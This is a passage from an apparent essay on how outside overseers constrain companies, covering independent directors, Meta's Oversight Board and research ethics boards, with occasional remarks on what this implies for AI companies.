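Independent directors have strong formal powers, but only as part of a board majority. The board hires, pays and can dismiss the chief executive, and it must approve the company's main plans. A director who loses a vote can do little except record an objection or resign.

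Shareholders elect directors, usually from a single list of candidates. After the Enron scandal the main US stock exchanges required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and reduced chief executives' direct influence over nominations. According to *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), chief executives still at least approve the candidates, and shareholders almost always elect them.

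Like the members of OpenAI's old board, most outside directors work part-time and depend on managers for information. In *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, Ravina and Sapienza mention the investor Warren Buffett's frequent complaint that executives keep such directors in the dark. Their own results suggest that independent directors know more at better-governed companies.

### Why managers may tell a tougher board less

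In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) explain how making a board more independent can leave it worse informed. In their model, the board advises the chief executive and monitors him, and it does both jobs better if he tells it what he knows. He wants the advice but dislikes being overruled, so he may tell less to a board that is more likely to overrule him.

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is. A more independent board finds it less costly to oppose the chief executive, so it monitors him more intensively.
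2. The chief executive learns something about the company's options. With probability *c*, the directors will not find it out unless he tells them.
3. He decides whether to tell them.
4. The directors do some research of their own and choose how hard to monitor. Their effort sets the probability, π, that they take control of the decision.
5. If they take control, they pick the project. Otherwise he picks it after hearing their advice.

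In simplified form, the CEO shares information with the board if *A* > Δπ × *L*, where *A* is the value to him of better advice, *L* is what he loses if the board takes control, and Δπ is how much his disclosure raises the chance of that. Suppose *A* is 10 and *L* is 50. If disclosure to a friendly board raises the chance by 10 percentage points, his expected loss is 5, so he talks. If the same disclosure to a tougher board would raise the chance by 40 points, his expected loss is 20, so he keeps quiet. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, because the CEO tells it more.

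The result depends on the assumption that the board cannot punish the chief executive for withholding information. Adams and Ferreira justify this assumption by noting that part-time directors may not know what information they need. An overseer with its own staff and direct access to test results would have less of this problem, because the chief executive would have fewer secrets to keep (a lower *c*).

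Adams and Ferreira also suggest separating the jobs of advising and overseeing managers, as several European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. The chief executive can then ask for advice without giving information to the people who might overrule him. In the United States, a board's audit committee does some of the work of a supervisory board. By the same reasoning, a safety committee that did not also advise managers on product strategy would probably learn more from them, or at least lose less information by being strict.

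A later model in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) predicts that friendly boards will be most common where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage. But companies need not become more secretive when their boards become more independent. Armstrong, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, studied companies that had to make their boards more independent and concluded that companies can adjust how transparent they are to suit what a particular board needs to know.

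Evidence on performance fits the idea that information matters. Because companies choose their own boards, comparing independent and less independent boards gives only weak evidence of what the directors achieve. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) addressed this problem in *When are outside directors effective?* by using the new rules, which forced some companies to add outsiders while others already had enough. Performance improved after outsiders joined companies that were easy to learn about, and worsened after they joined companies that were hard to learn about. The study judged this difficulty partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how accurate their forecasts were.

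A company developing an unfamiliar technology in secret is probably hard to learn about, so the finding is discouraging for its outside directors. However, the finding is about financial performance, and a director who blocked a profitable but dangerous product would count as a failure in this kind of study.

### Who votes against managers

Companies in most countries keep directors' votes private. In 2004 China's securities regulator began requiring listed companies to publish them, along with the dissenters' names and reasons. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every proposal from 2004 to 2012 that at least one independent director voted against or abstained on. They found 859, from 609 meetings.

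Dissent occurred in about 0.6 per cent of board meetings. Only 5.9 per cent of independent directors dissented at least once in the nine years, and about two-thirds of the disputed proposals had a single dissenter. Dissent is also rare outside China, where business culture may favour consensus. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of Israeli boards in which directors disagreed with the chief executive in about 2 per cent of meetings.

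To find out who dissents, the researchers compared directors who voted on the same proposal at the same company, so the differences between them could not come from some directors seeing worse proposals. On the divided boards they studied, an independent director had an average 34 per cent chance of dissenting.

Directors with more to lose from offending managers dissented less. Chinese independent directors can serve two three-year terms. Those in their first term, who still needed reappointment, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent. They had reason to be careful, because 45 per cent of dissenters were reappointed, compared with 56 per cent of their colleagues. Directors who shared a home town, university or former employer with the company's leaders also dissented less.

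Directors with a reputation to protect dissented more, whether reputation was measured by press coverage or by seats on other boards. Younger directors, with longer careers ahead of them, dissented more than older ones, but only if they were already well known. Lawyers were the profession most likely to object, probably because they understood the legal risks. Their odds of objecting were nearly twice those of the comparison group. Chief executives and chairs of other companies were the least likely to object.

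The data also give some indirect evidence about proposals that managers never make, which the study of presidential vetoes could not observe. Second-term directors were more willing to dissent from a given proposal, but boards with more of them had no more dissent overall, and perhaps slightly less. Jiang and colleagues think managers avoided bringing doubtful proposals to directors who were ready to object. If so, the 0.6 per cent figure understates the directors' influence by an unknown amount.

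### What happens after a dissent

Ninety-two per cent of the disputed proposals passed anyway. Independent directors usually hold about a third of the seats on a Chinese board, and Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms* notes that they lack the votes to block proposals that need a majority.

The dissenters' votes had more effect outside the boardroom. News coverage of the company jumped, and its share price fell by between 2.0 and 2.6 per cent relative to the market over the surrounding 21 trading days. Banks lent the company less, and the regulator almost always investigated. In June 2004, for example, three independent directors of Ha Ci voted against deals its controlling shareholders had proposed. The regulator opened an investigation at once, named the dissent as the reason, and penalised the company and its chairman.

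Jiang and colleagues call this passive monitoring, because the director supplies information and others act on it. They acknowledge that some directors may have objected because they already expected the regulator to intervene. Even so, dissent in China depends heavily on the rule that makes it public and on a regulator that reads the disclosures, both of which are missing when a director objects alone in a private boardroom.

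Dissent was risky for careers in the short run. About 10.7 per cent of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1 per cent of other directors, and the added risk fell mainly on younger and less known directors. Over the next three years, however, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues who had stayed silent. When the regulator punished a company's directors for wrongdoing, dissent also reduced an independent director's chance of a penalty from about 44 to 31 per cent.

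One director's dissent seemed to protect silent colleagues as well as the dissenter, though less reliably. That gives each director a reason to let someone else object, which may help explain why most dissenters objected alone.

Later work gives some evidence that companies with more dissent behave better. In *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, Cao, Xuan and colleagues studied a Chinese experiment in which a quasi-official investor bought a small number of shares in certain companies. These companies had more dissenting votes from independent directors than other companies, less manipulation of earnings and less tunnelling, in which controlling shareholders divert a company's assets to themselves. The investor may have caused all three changes directly, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dissent, but it suggests that directors object more readily when somebody with official backing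 is watching.

Some directors prefer to leave. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* examines a Chinese law that sharply raised the penalties for failing to detect false accounts. More directors resigned, especially from companies more likely to misreport, and many had dissented first. Such a resignation is a useful warning to outsiders, but it is less reassuring for the company's customers because the director most worried about the accounts is no longer there to check them.

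### Independent on paper

Independent directors' loyalty to whoever appointed them appears to strongly affect whether they dissent. Ma and Khanna's *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* found that Chinese directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before.

Coles and colleagues measured this kind of loyalty at many US companies between 1996 and 2010. They call a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the chief executive took office, and define a board's co-option as the share of its directors who are co-opted. The average was 0.47. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office made up only 35 per cent of the average board.

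An increase of one standard deviation in co-option, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, weakened the link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal by about two-thirds. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay and invested more in buildings and equipment. The usual measure, the share of directors who are formally independent, explained little of these differences. Co-opted independent directors behaved much like other co-opted directors, while independent directors who predated the chief executive were associated with stricter oversight.

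The measure is crude. A director who joined after the chief executive may owe him nothing, and the directors who hired the chief executive may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Co-option also rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays, although the results held after adjusting for tenure. Coles and colleagues also tested their results using the same reforms as Duchin and colleagues. Companies that lacked enough independent directors had to appoint new ones, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive. The reforms therefore made boards both more independent and more co-opted, and the results mostly held.

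Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, studied corporate misconduct, an outcome closer to safety. They matched the co-option figures to penalties against US companies from 2001 to 2015. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was associated with 4.3 per cent more misconduct, equivalent to about $323,000 in extra fines, and the association was stronger for environmental and workplace violations than for others. Co-opted directors also attended fewer meetings and put fewer items on the agenda. The results were consistent at companies whose chief executives had died suddenly, a change the board had not planned. However, the effect is modest, and penalties cover only the offences that authorities caught.

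In this study co-option did more harm where directors worried more about their careers, but in China career worries made well-known directors bolder. The difference may depend on who offers directors their next job. Executives of other companies hold about half of independent seats in the United States but only 14 per cent in the Chinese sample, so an American director who wants another seat may have more reason to seem agreeable to chief executives.

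Weak oversight can have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, because managers who do not fear dismissal can take more risks. Investors may welcome weaker oversight if it brings more innovation, but a safety overseer's job is to question some of the risks managers take.

### Risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer is an employee, so fails every formal test of independence, but works at the bank full time and can see its positions. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether banks that gave the officer real standing lost less in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

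They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets. Their index of risk management combines six facts about each bank: whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. They measured tail risk, the danger of very large losses, as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days.

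During the crisis, banks that had scored higher on the index beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11 per cent lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, tail risk was between 5 and 13 per cent lower, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7 per cent on its worst days, so a reduction of that size would make the fall between 4.5 and 4.1 per cent.

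By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, so having one cannot explain the differences between banks in the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously the possibility that banks satisfy their supervisors by appointing risk managers who have no real powers. Across the whole period, the risk officer was an executive in only 40 per cent of cases and among the five best-paid people in 21 per cent.

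Cautious banks may also choose both low risks and strong risk officers, in which case the officers would deserve less credit. There is some sign of this, since banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks. But the association between risk management and tail risk remained when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, and further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not fully explain it. Banks with strong risk management also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities in the crisis, but this difference largely disappeared after a fuller adjustment for size.

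### Ice cream and aeroplanes

Before 2019, US directors had little reason to fear a lawsuit for failing to ask about safety. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts had required directors since the 1996 *Caremark* decision to make a good-faith effort to set up some system for monitoring legal compliance. Shareholders who sued under this rule nearly always lost, because the courts accepted almost any system.

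In 2015 listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company, killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder sued, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. At one meeting the directors heard favourable news about food safety but did not receive other reports that were much worse.

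Blue Bell replied that it had complied with food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this showed what managers had done, but did not amount to monitoring by the board. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to oversee it themselves.

The court also considered one director's personal ties as well as his formal position. He had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years and owed his rise to the chief executive's family, which had helped to raise money for a college building named after him. He had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, but the court did not think that vote made him independent enough to decide whether to sue the chief executive.

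Boeing's board faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Nearly all of its directors were formally independent, and many had distinguished careers. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that shareholders had plausibly alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss safety, and that managers had no procedure for bringing safety concerns to the board. After the first crash, the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. The federal aviation regulator had certified the aircraft, but that did not excuse the board from monitoring its safety.

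Neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience.

These rulings oblige boards to set up a way for bad news to reach them, which addresses the weakness in Adams and Ferreira's model more directly than adding another independent director would. A manager who must report every failed test to a committee has less freedom to withhold bad results. But the duty is minimal, and directors who receive the reports, discuss them in good faith and then approve a dangerous product will probably not be liable. The duty is also strongest where regulators have already set rules, and few such rules may apply to an AI company.

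### Expertise or independence?

Formal independence predicts restraint less well than expertise does. Independence explained little in the US data, and Boeing's board had a high degree of it. At the banks, expertise was part of an index that predicted smaller losses, but Ellul and Yerramilli did not test it separately from rank, pay and frequent meetings.

Knowing an industry does not seem to make a director more willing to object. In China, extra years as a director in the same industry made no clear difference to how often directors dissented. Heads of other companies, who presumably understand business well, objected least. The lawyers' record suggests that personal liability matters more. Expertise helps an overseer recognise a problem, but their willingness to act on it seems to depend mostly on who appointed them and who can offer them their next job.

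Boards may also treat expertise as a substitute for other controls. Banks whose independent directors had more financial experience had weaker risk management, perhaps because those directors thought they could judge the risks themselves. An AI company might make the same mistake if it appoints a famous computer scientist to its board.

All of this evidence concerns companies whose directors are supposed to protect shareholders, and most of it measures restraint by what shareholders gain or lose. A bank's tail risk, for example, is the risk of large losses to its own investors. If a product harms outsiders without costing the company money, a fully independent and well-informed director might still vote to sell it. Financial data also include very few disasters, so they can't show whether a board would stop a project with a small chance of causing one. Even in the Delaware cases, the shareholders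 sued on behalf of the company, so the settlement money went to Blue Bell and Boeing rather than to the families of the people who died.

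## Can a respected body bind the company that funds it? Meta's Oversight Board

Company directors answer mainly to shareholders, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also set up a body of outsiders, the Oversight Board, to protect its users. The board hears appeals over what Meta takes down or leaves up. It has eminent members, a large budget and no legal power over Meta, so it is close to a pure case of high reputation and weak powers. Meta will mostly follow even the board's expensive decisions if the legitimacy view is right, and ignore them if the power view is right.

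### What the Board can decide

In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Evelyn Douek (2024) traces the Board to the 2018 scandals over Russian influence operations on Facebook and the misuse of its users' data. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, suggested a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" a little over a week before his first hearing in Congress. Noah Feldman, the law professor who had proposed the idea to the company, wanted a counterweight to censorship. Zuckerberg emphasized independence more, because it would assure users that Meta was not making decisions about content for commercial reasons.

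The first members, announced in May 2020, included former judges, law professors, politicians, journalists and a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, but no engineers. They work part-time and can serve up to three terms of three years. Under its charter, the Board was expected to have 40 members, but in 2023 it settled on 26.

Users can appeal to the Board, and Meta can refer cases to it. The charter makes the Board's rulings on individual posts binding but provides no means of enforcement. Meta should also apply each ruling to identical posts in a similar context. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for example, the Board found that a deepfake Meta had left up contained hate speech against refugees, and ordered its removal. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to respond publicly.

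A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Board's rulings and its recommendations. In June 2023 the Board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents. It also recommended suspending his accounts. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

The Board's remit was narrow from the start. When Douek wrote, it could not review decisions about accounts, advertising, groups, platform design or how widely the platforms spread a post. It has since looked at some of these areas. In June 2026 it raised concerns about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

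### Who appoints, pays and can close it

Meta funds the Board through a Delaware trust. It committed $130 million at the start and added $150 million in 2022. Particle News reports a further contribution of undisclosed size (*Meta provides extra funding to oversight board to secure operations through 2028*). The trustees approve the reappointment of Board members, and only the trustees can remove them. Meta helped choose the original members, but the Board now selects new ones itself.

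These arrangements protect individual members well, but the trust agreement, last amended in December 2025, gives the trustees less security (Oversight Board, 2026).

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing trustees | Meta |
| Choosing the trustees' chair, who breaks ties | Meta |
| Dismissing a trustee without cause | A majority of the trustees at any time, or Meta at certain times |
| Adding money | Meta, "in its sole and absolute discretion" |
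| Changing the trust agreement | The trustees, with Meta's consent |
| Changing the Board's charter | A majority of trustees, with the consent of Meta and a majority of Board members |
| Revoking the trust | Nobody |
| Liquidating the company that runs the Board | The trustees, with Meta's consent |

A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and the first twelve months of each later one. The published text gives the second period as "sixtwelve (612) months", apparently because somebody changed six to twelve and left both in. Meta therefore never has to wait more than 18 months to dismiss a trustee, and since it also appoints the successors, it could replace all the trustees in about that time. The new ones would still have a legal duty to serve the trust's purpose, which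 includes protecting the Board's independence.

Meta has also gained more freedom to replace the chair. Under the *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), Meta could remove a chair only for breaking the rules of the role. It no longer needs that reason, but it now needs most of the trustees to consent.

Meta cannot close the Board on its own. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees choose together. But Meta could stop contributing and wait for the money to run out. The agreement's commitment to follow the Board's decisions is also weaker than the charter's, since Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" decisions on individual posts.

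### How often Meta complies

Douek reviewed the Board's decisions up to June 2023 and found that Meta had not regularly overruled it, contrary to what many critics expected. But Meta gives up very little by obeying a ruling on one post, and neither Meta nor the Board has published how many identical posts the company treats the same way. The direct reach of the binding rulings is therefore unknown.

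Following the Board's recommendations can require much more of Meta. By the end of 2023 the Board had made 251 recommendations, and Meta had declined 50 of them. That record looks impressive, given that the company was free to ignore the advice.

The other 201 are harder to interpret, because Meta largely decides what counts as implementing a recommendation. At first it described itself as "committed to action" even when it only cited existing work. After Douek criticised this, Meta created a separate category for work already under way, but its classifications remained generous. When the Board asked it to spend more on digital literacy programmes, Meta promised to continue rolling out the existing ones and recorded the recommendation as implemented in full. It has also repeatedly postponed deadlines, and some of the changes might have happened without the Board.

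A simple count also gives every recommendation equal weight. Meta agreed to the Board's recommendation to translate its rules into Punjabi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. But it did not meaningfully carry out the recommended investigation into whether Facebook had helped cause the attack on the US Capitol.

Full implementation of a recommendation is not evidence that the change helped anyone. Many recommendations are for clearer rules or more detailed notices to users, and Douek doubts that anybody knows whether these make moderation fairer. In early 2023 the Board published its first data on the effects of its recommendations, which showed that Meta was sending more posts to human reviewers. Douek objects that this still measures procedure, because more human review is an improvement only if the reviewers make better decisions.

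The Board's overturn rate has a similar problem. In its first year, the Board overturned 70 per cent of the Meta decisions it ruled on. But Meta often admits a mistake as soon as the Board selects a case, and the Board still records the decision as overturned. In 2022 Meta concluded it had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted. Finding these errors is useful, but it does not show that the Board can impose a decision Meta opposes.

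### The ruling on Donald Trump

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol, and asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the restrictions on his accounts but objected to the open-ended penalty, and gave the company six months to decide again. Facebook changed the suspension to two years and restored his accounts in early 2023.

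Facebook complied with the Board's ruling on Trump, but the ruling required little. Facebook could either ban him permanently or reinstate him, as long as it gave reasons consistent with its rules. Douek regards the ruling as avoidance. The Board looked tough by criticising the company's procedure, but it left the unpopular choice to Facebook, so Facebook had no final decision on Trump to defy.

An appeal body that finds no rule behind a penalty can reasonably tell the company to write one, and the Board would have had to invent a rule to decide Trump's penalty itself. But the Board also handed decisions back to Meta in other cases, which weakens this defence. In July 2022 Meta asked whether it should keep removing misinformation about Covid-19. Nine months later the Board told it to keep the policy for the time being, consult more widely and reassess each of the 80 claims it was removing.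 In a case about nudity, the Board told Meta to define clear criteria that respected human rights, which was arguably the Board's own job.

### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. It also relaxed its rules on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta had not asked the Board for an advisory opinion on either change, and the charter did not require it to.

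The Board initially welcomed the new approach to fact-checking and said it looked forward to learning the details, which suggests that it had not helped draft them. By April it was complaining that Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure. It also objected that Meta had published nothing about whether it had first examined their effects on human rights, but Meta kept the new approach.

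This was a more important test than the Trump case, because Meta was changing general rules that affect far more posts than the Board could review. The Board's good reputation gave it no say in the decision. One likely reason is that its admirers were mostly scholars, journalists and human rights groups, while Meta then had more reason to please an incoming president who had long accused it of censorship. Zuckerberg described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point. An overseer's reputation gives it influence over a company only while the company cares about the people who respect the overseer.

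### Elections and fact-checking in 2026

In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs criticised Meta over two mistakes at politically sensitive times. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement opposed to Trump, before the US midterm elections. It had also restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression.

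Meta's cross-check programme gives important accounts a human review before Meta acts against them. In 2021 the Oversight Board found that Meta had not been fully open with it about the programme, and the bad publicity probably helped persuade Meta to ask for the Board's advice. Five years later, the Board was still trying to find out from the outside why the No Kings accounts, which were obvious candidates for cross-check, had not been in it (Oversight Board, 2026).

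The statement also returned to a recommendation the Board made after Brazil's 2022 election, which asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well its efforts to protect elections work and to share the results. By October 2026 Meta still had no public measures of this kind, although it often published figures on activity, such as the number of accounts removed. Meta had an obvious reason to delay, because better figures would have made its failures easier to see.

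Fact-checking also remained contentious. Meta had decided to use Community Notes without consulting the Board, but in November 2025 it asked the Board which countries to leave out if Meta extended the system beyond the United States. By October 2026 the Board had issued a statement on Meta's tests of the system in 16 Latin American countries.

### Douek's argument

Douek credits the Board with real independence. In one of its first cases, Meta had already restored a post about breast cancer and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board took the case anyway and told Meta that it had misread the charter, which Meta had written. The Board also adopted international human rights law as its main standard, although its founding documents did not require this, and overturned a decision because Meta's rules did not meet that standard.

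She also thinks the Board won a surprising amount of legitimacy. Critics had called it "toothless" and a "folly", but within a few years the main legal databases were listing its decisions alongside those of government agencies. The *Harvard Law Review* had also published a comment on one decision, and Israel's Supreme Court had cited the Board as an example of the due process available to Meta's users.

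She argues that the Board earned this respect while neglecting the hardest part of its job, which was to explain how principles designed to restrain governments should apply to a private company that moderates millions of posts a day. It often announces what human rights law requires without showing why. In 2022, for example, it accepted a warning screen over a video of a wounded person in Sudan, then five months later rejected one over a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body in Ukraine. The second decision listed the first among its sources but did not explain the difference.

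Douek attributes this to the Board's incentives. It needs public approval, because its only hold over Meta is the embarrassment it can cause. People will dismiss it as a front for the company if it is too gentle, but if it is too demanding, Meta may ignore it, which would make it look weak and easier to ignore next time. The safest course is to criticise Meta often, mostly about procedure, and avoid firm answers to divisive questions. One member said openly that "we can't be too tough" in case the experiment failed at the start. Douek compares the Board to courts under authoritarian governments, which can be fairly independent as long as they stay away from what matters most to the regime.

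According to this argument, perceived legitimacy is a poor goal for an overseer because it can grow without benefiting the people the overseer is meant to protect. Giving reasons, holding consultations and hearing appeals all look like good governance, and observers who are relieved that somebody is overseeing Meta may not ask what these procedures achieve.

Her evidence of legitimacy comes almost entirely from lawyers, academics, journalists and officials. It shows that these groups take the Board seriously, but includes little about ordinary users, who may never have heard of it. In 2022 the Board received about one appeal for every 10,000 posts that Meta acted against, and only 2.5 per cent as many appeals as Meta itself received. Her review also ends in mid-2023. The Board has since criticised Meta over sensitive matters, including elections, which somewhat weakens the charge of timidity.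 But public criticism is the kind of toughness she predicted, and the unanswered request for election measures suggests that Meta can tolerate it.

### Does the Board protect free expression?

The Board itself takes a much more favourable view, and titled the account of its first five years *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. It can fairly say that it corrected errors nobody else would have corrected and made Meta explain decisions the company used to make in secret.

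A working paper summarised by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is less favourable. Its author, who had worked on Meta's content policy team and volunteered to support the new Board, examined over 100 of the Board's cases to see whether they had advanced free expression. The Board corrected mistakes in dozens of cases, mostly by restoring posts, and made Meta's rules clearer. Of the decisions that set a broader norm, about 60 per cent expanded expression and 40 per cent restricted it, but the restrictive ones were generally more forceful and set wider precedents.

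The study also found that the Board allowed posts with a left-wing slant to stay up 90 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those with a right-wing slant. The gap could reflect bias among the members, but the percentages alone do not establish unequal treatment, because the Board selects its own cases and the two groups of posts may have differed in how clearly they broke Meta's rules. The gap could still harm the Board's standing with conservatives, and survey experiments suggest that Republicans are already more sceptical of expert panels.

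Douek and the Cato author both find the Board's record mixed, but they want different changes. The Cato author wants new members and staff who care more about free expression, and would make it harder for the Board to pass recommendations that restrict speech. Douek points out that many people think Meta leaves too much harmful material up, so the Board's success cannot be judged by the number of restored posts alone. She wants the Board to state its goals and measure its progress toward them.

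### Would participation give it firmer ground?

If disputes over speech are partly disputes over values, experts have no special claim to settle them. Some scholars therefore think the Board would be more legitimate if the people it affects had more influence over its decisions. The legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin, for example, criticizes the Board for mostly applying human rights law as a "view from nowhere", despite its interest in consulting outsiders.

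The Board invites public comments, and they have sometimes influenced its decisions. In a case about nudity and gender identity, comments from transgender and non-binary people persuaded it that Meta's rules affected them unequally, and it recommended changing the rules. Usually, though, the Board only summarises the comments briefly. It received 9,666 in the Trump case and did not explain whether they had influenced the ruling.

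The Board also receives few comments, and most come from richer, English-speaking regions. In the second half of 2023 it received 245 across all its cases. Dvoskin herself warns that civil society groups may lack the resources to answer every request for their views. A randomly selected panel of users would be more representative than the people who choose to write in, and might give the Board a better claim to speak for the public. But Meta would still control the Board's funding and decide which recommendations to accept.

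In September 2020, before the official Board had decided a case, a group of Facebook's critics launched a rival, the Real Facebook Oversight Board. They objected that a body created and paid for by the company could not hold it to account. The rival's members included the investor Roger McNamee and the journalist Maria Ressa, who called the official Board a sham in *Time* magazine in January 2021. Ressa shared the Nobel Peace Prize later that year, so both bodies had a Nobel laureate among their members.

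The rival group had a stronger claim to independence and could criticise any part of Facebook's business, but Facebook had not promised to restore posts on its orders or answer its questions. Both groups had distinguished members, so their members' standing alone cannot explain why the official Board had more effect on the company. Meta had agreed in advance to obey some of the official Board's decisions and respond to the rest.

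### What its reputation bought

Because of that agreement and the publicity its decisions attract, the Board has won some changes that other outsiders could not. Activists had complained for years about Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine. After the Board recommended an independent review, Meta commissioned one. The review found that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta also agreed to tell users when it had removed their posts at a government's request. Meta said that the Board's advice went further than it had expected and that some recommendations would take years of investment. The prediction that a company will ignore all expensive recommendations is therefore too strong.

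The Board also obtained information from Meta, which fully answered 86 per cent of its questions in 2022, and it published some of the answers. Lawmakers have used the Board's decisions to put pressure on Meta, for example by pointing out that the company had rejected its own Board's advice. Dissenting directors in China have their effect in much the same way. However, the Board depends more on the company than those directors do, because Meta can refuse to answer a question if it decides that the information is not reasonably required, and the Board cannot appeal.

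Despite its reputation, the Board had no vote on Meta's changes of January 2025, no right to see documents and no guaranteed income. Meta can also withdraw a request for the Board's advice. In 2022 it withdrew one about moderation during Russia's war in Ukraine, against the Board's wishes.

It is also unclear how much credibility Meta has gained from funding the Board. Douek notes that Meta did not seem to attract less criticism for reinstating Trump than Twitter or YouTube did, though they made the same decision without any comparable review. If the Board does little to protect Meta from criticism, Meta has less reason to keep funding it, and the trust agreement does not require the company to replenish the fund.

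## Does a legal veto survive resentment? Research ethics boards

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) must approve most medical and social research on human subjects before it starts, and the law lets them stop a study outright. Many scientists resent these ethics boards, whereas Meta's Oversight Board is widely respected but has little power. If the power view is right, scientists will grumble but obey. If the legitimacy view is right, they will comply on paper, evade the boards where they can and press for their abolition. Half a century of experience gives some support to both views.

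### How a board gets its veto

The boards owe their legal powers to a scandal. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, that followed hundreds of African American men, many of whom had syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but that the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Among other scandals, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected elderly patients with live cancer cells in 1963 without telling them what the injections contained.

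Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any institution that wanted a federal health grant or contract for research on people to set up a board to review that research. The Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991, extended similar requirements to research supported by other parts of the government. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, which apply regardless of who pays for the trial.

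A board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no tie to the institution. It checks that researchers minimise the risks, select subjects fairly and tell them enough to decide whether to take part. It can approve the study, demand changes or reject it. A majority of members must meet to review riskier studies, and they usually have to review them again every year. A single experienced member can approve many low-risk studies.

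Under federal regulations, an institution's managers may block a study that its board has approved, but they "may not approve" one that the board has not. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reminded one institution of this rule after criticising its board. A board can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

This veto needs very little cooperation, unlike the dismissal of Sam Altman. A rejected study has no permission to begin, and the university risks its federal funding if the study goes ahead anyway.

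The boards have considerable power but much less independence. Most belong to universities, and their members are largely staff who review their colleagues' work without pay. *Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) found that members may want to help the researchers they review or may be competing with them. GAO cites a survey, published in 2015, of industry ties among board members at academic institutions. Of the members with a conflict of interest, 25 per cent had voted on a study it affected, which the rules forbid.

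### What scientists want from a board

For *What Scientists Want from Their Research Ethics Committee* (2006), the psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel, Gerald Koocher and Barbara Tabachnick asked 886 experienced scientists to rate the importance of 45 descriptions of how a board might behave. The scientists put a high value on fairness and respectful treatment, as theories of procedural justice predict, and biomedical and social scientists differed little. In *The Ethics Police*, Klitzman (2011) summarises research on scientists' attitudes as showing that they tend to care more about whether a board treats researchers fairly than about whether it protects the subjects.

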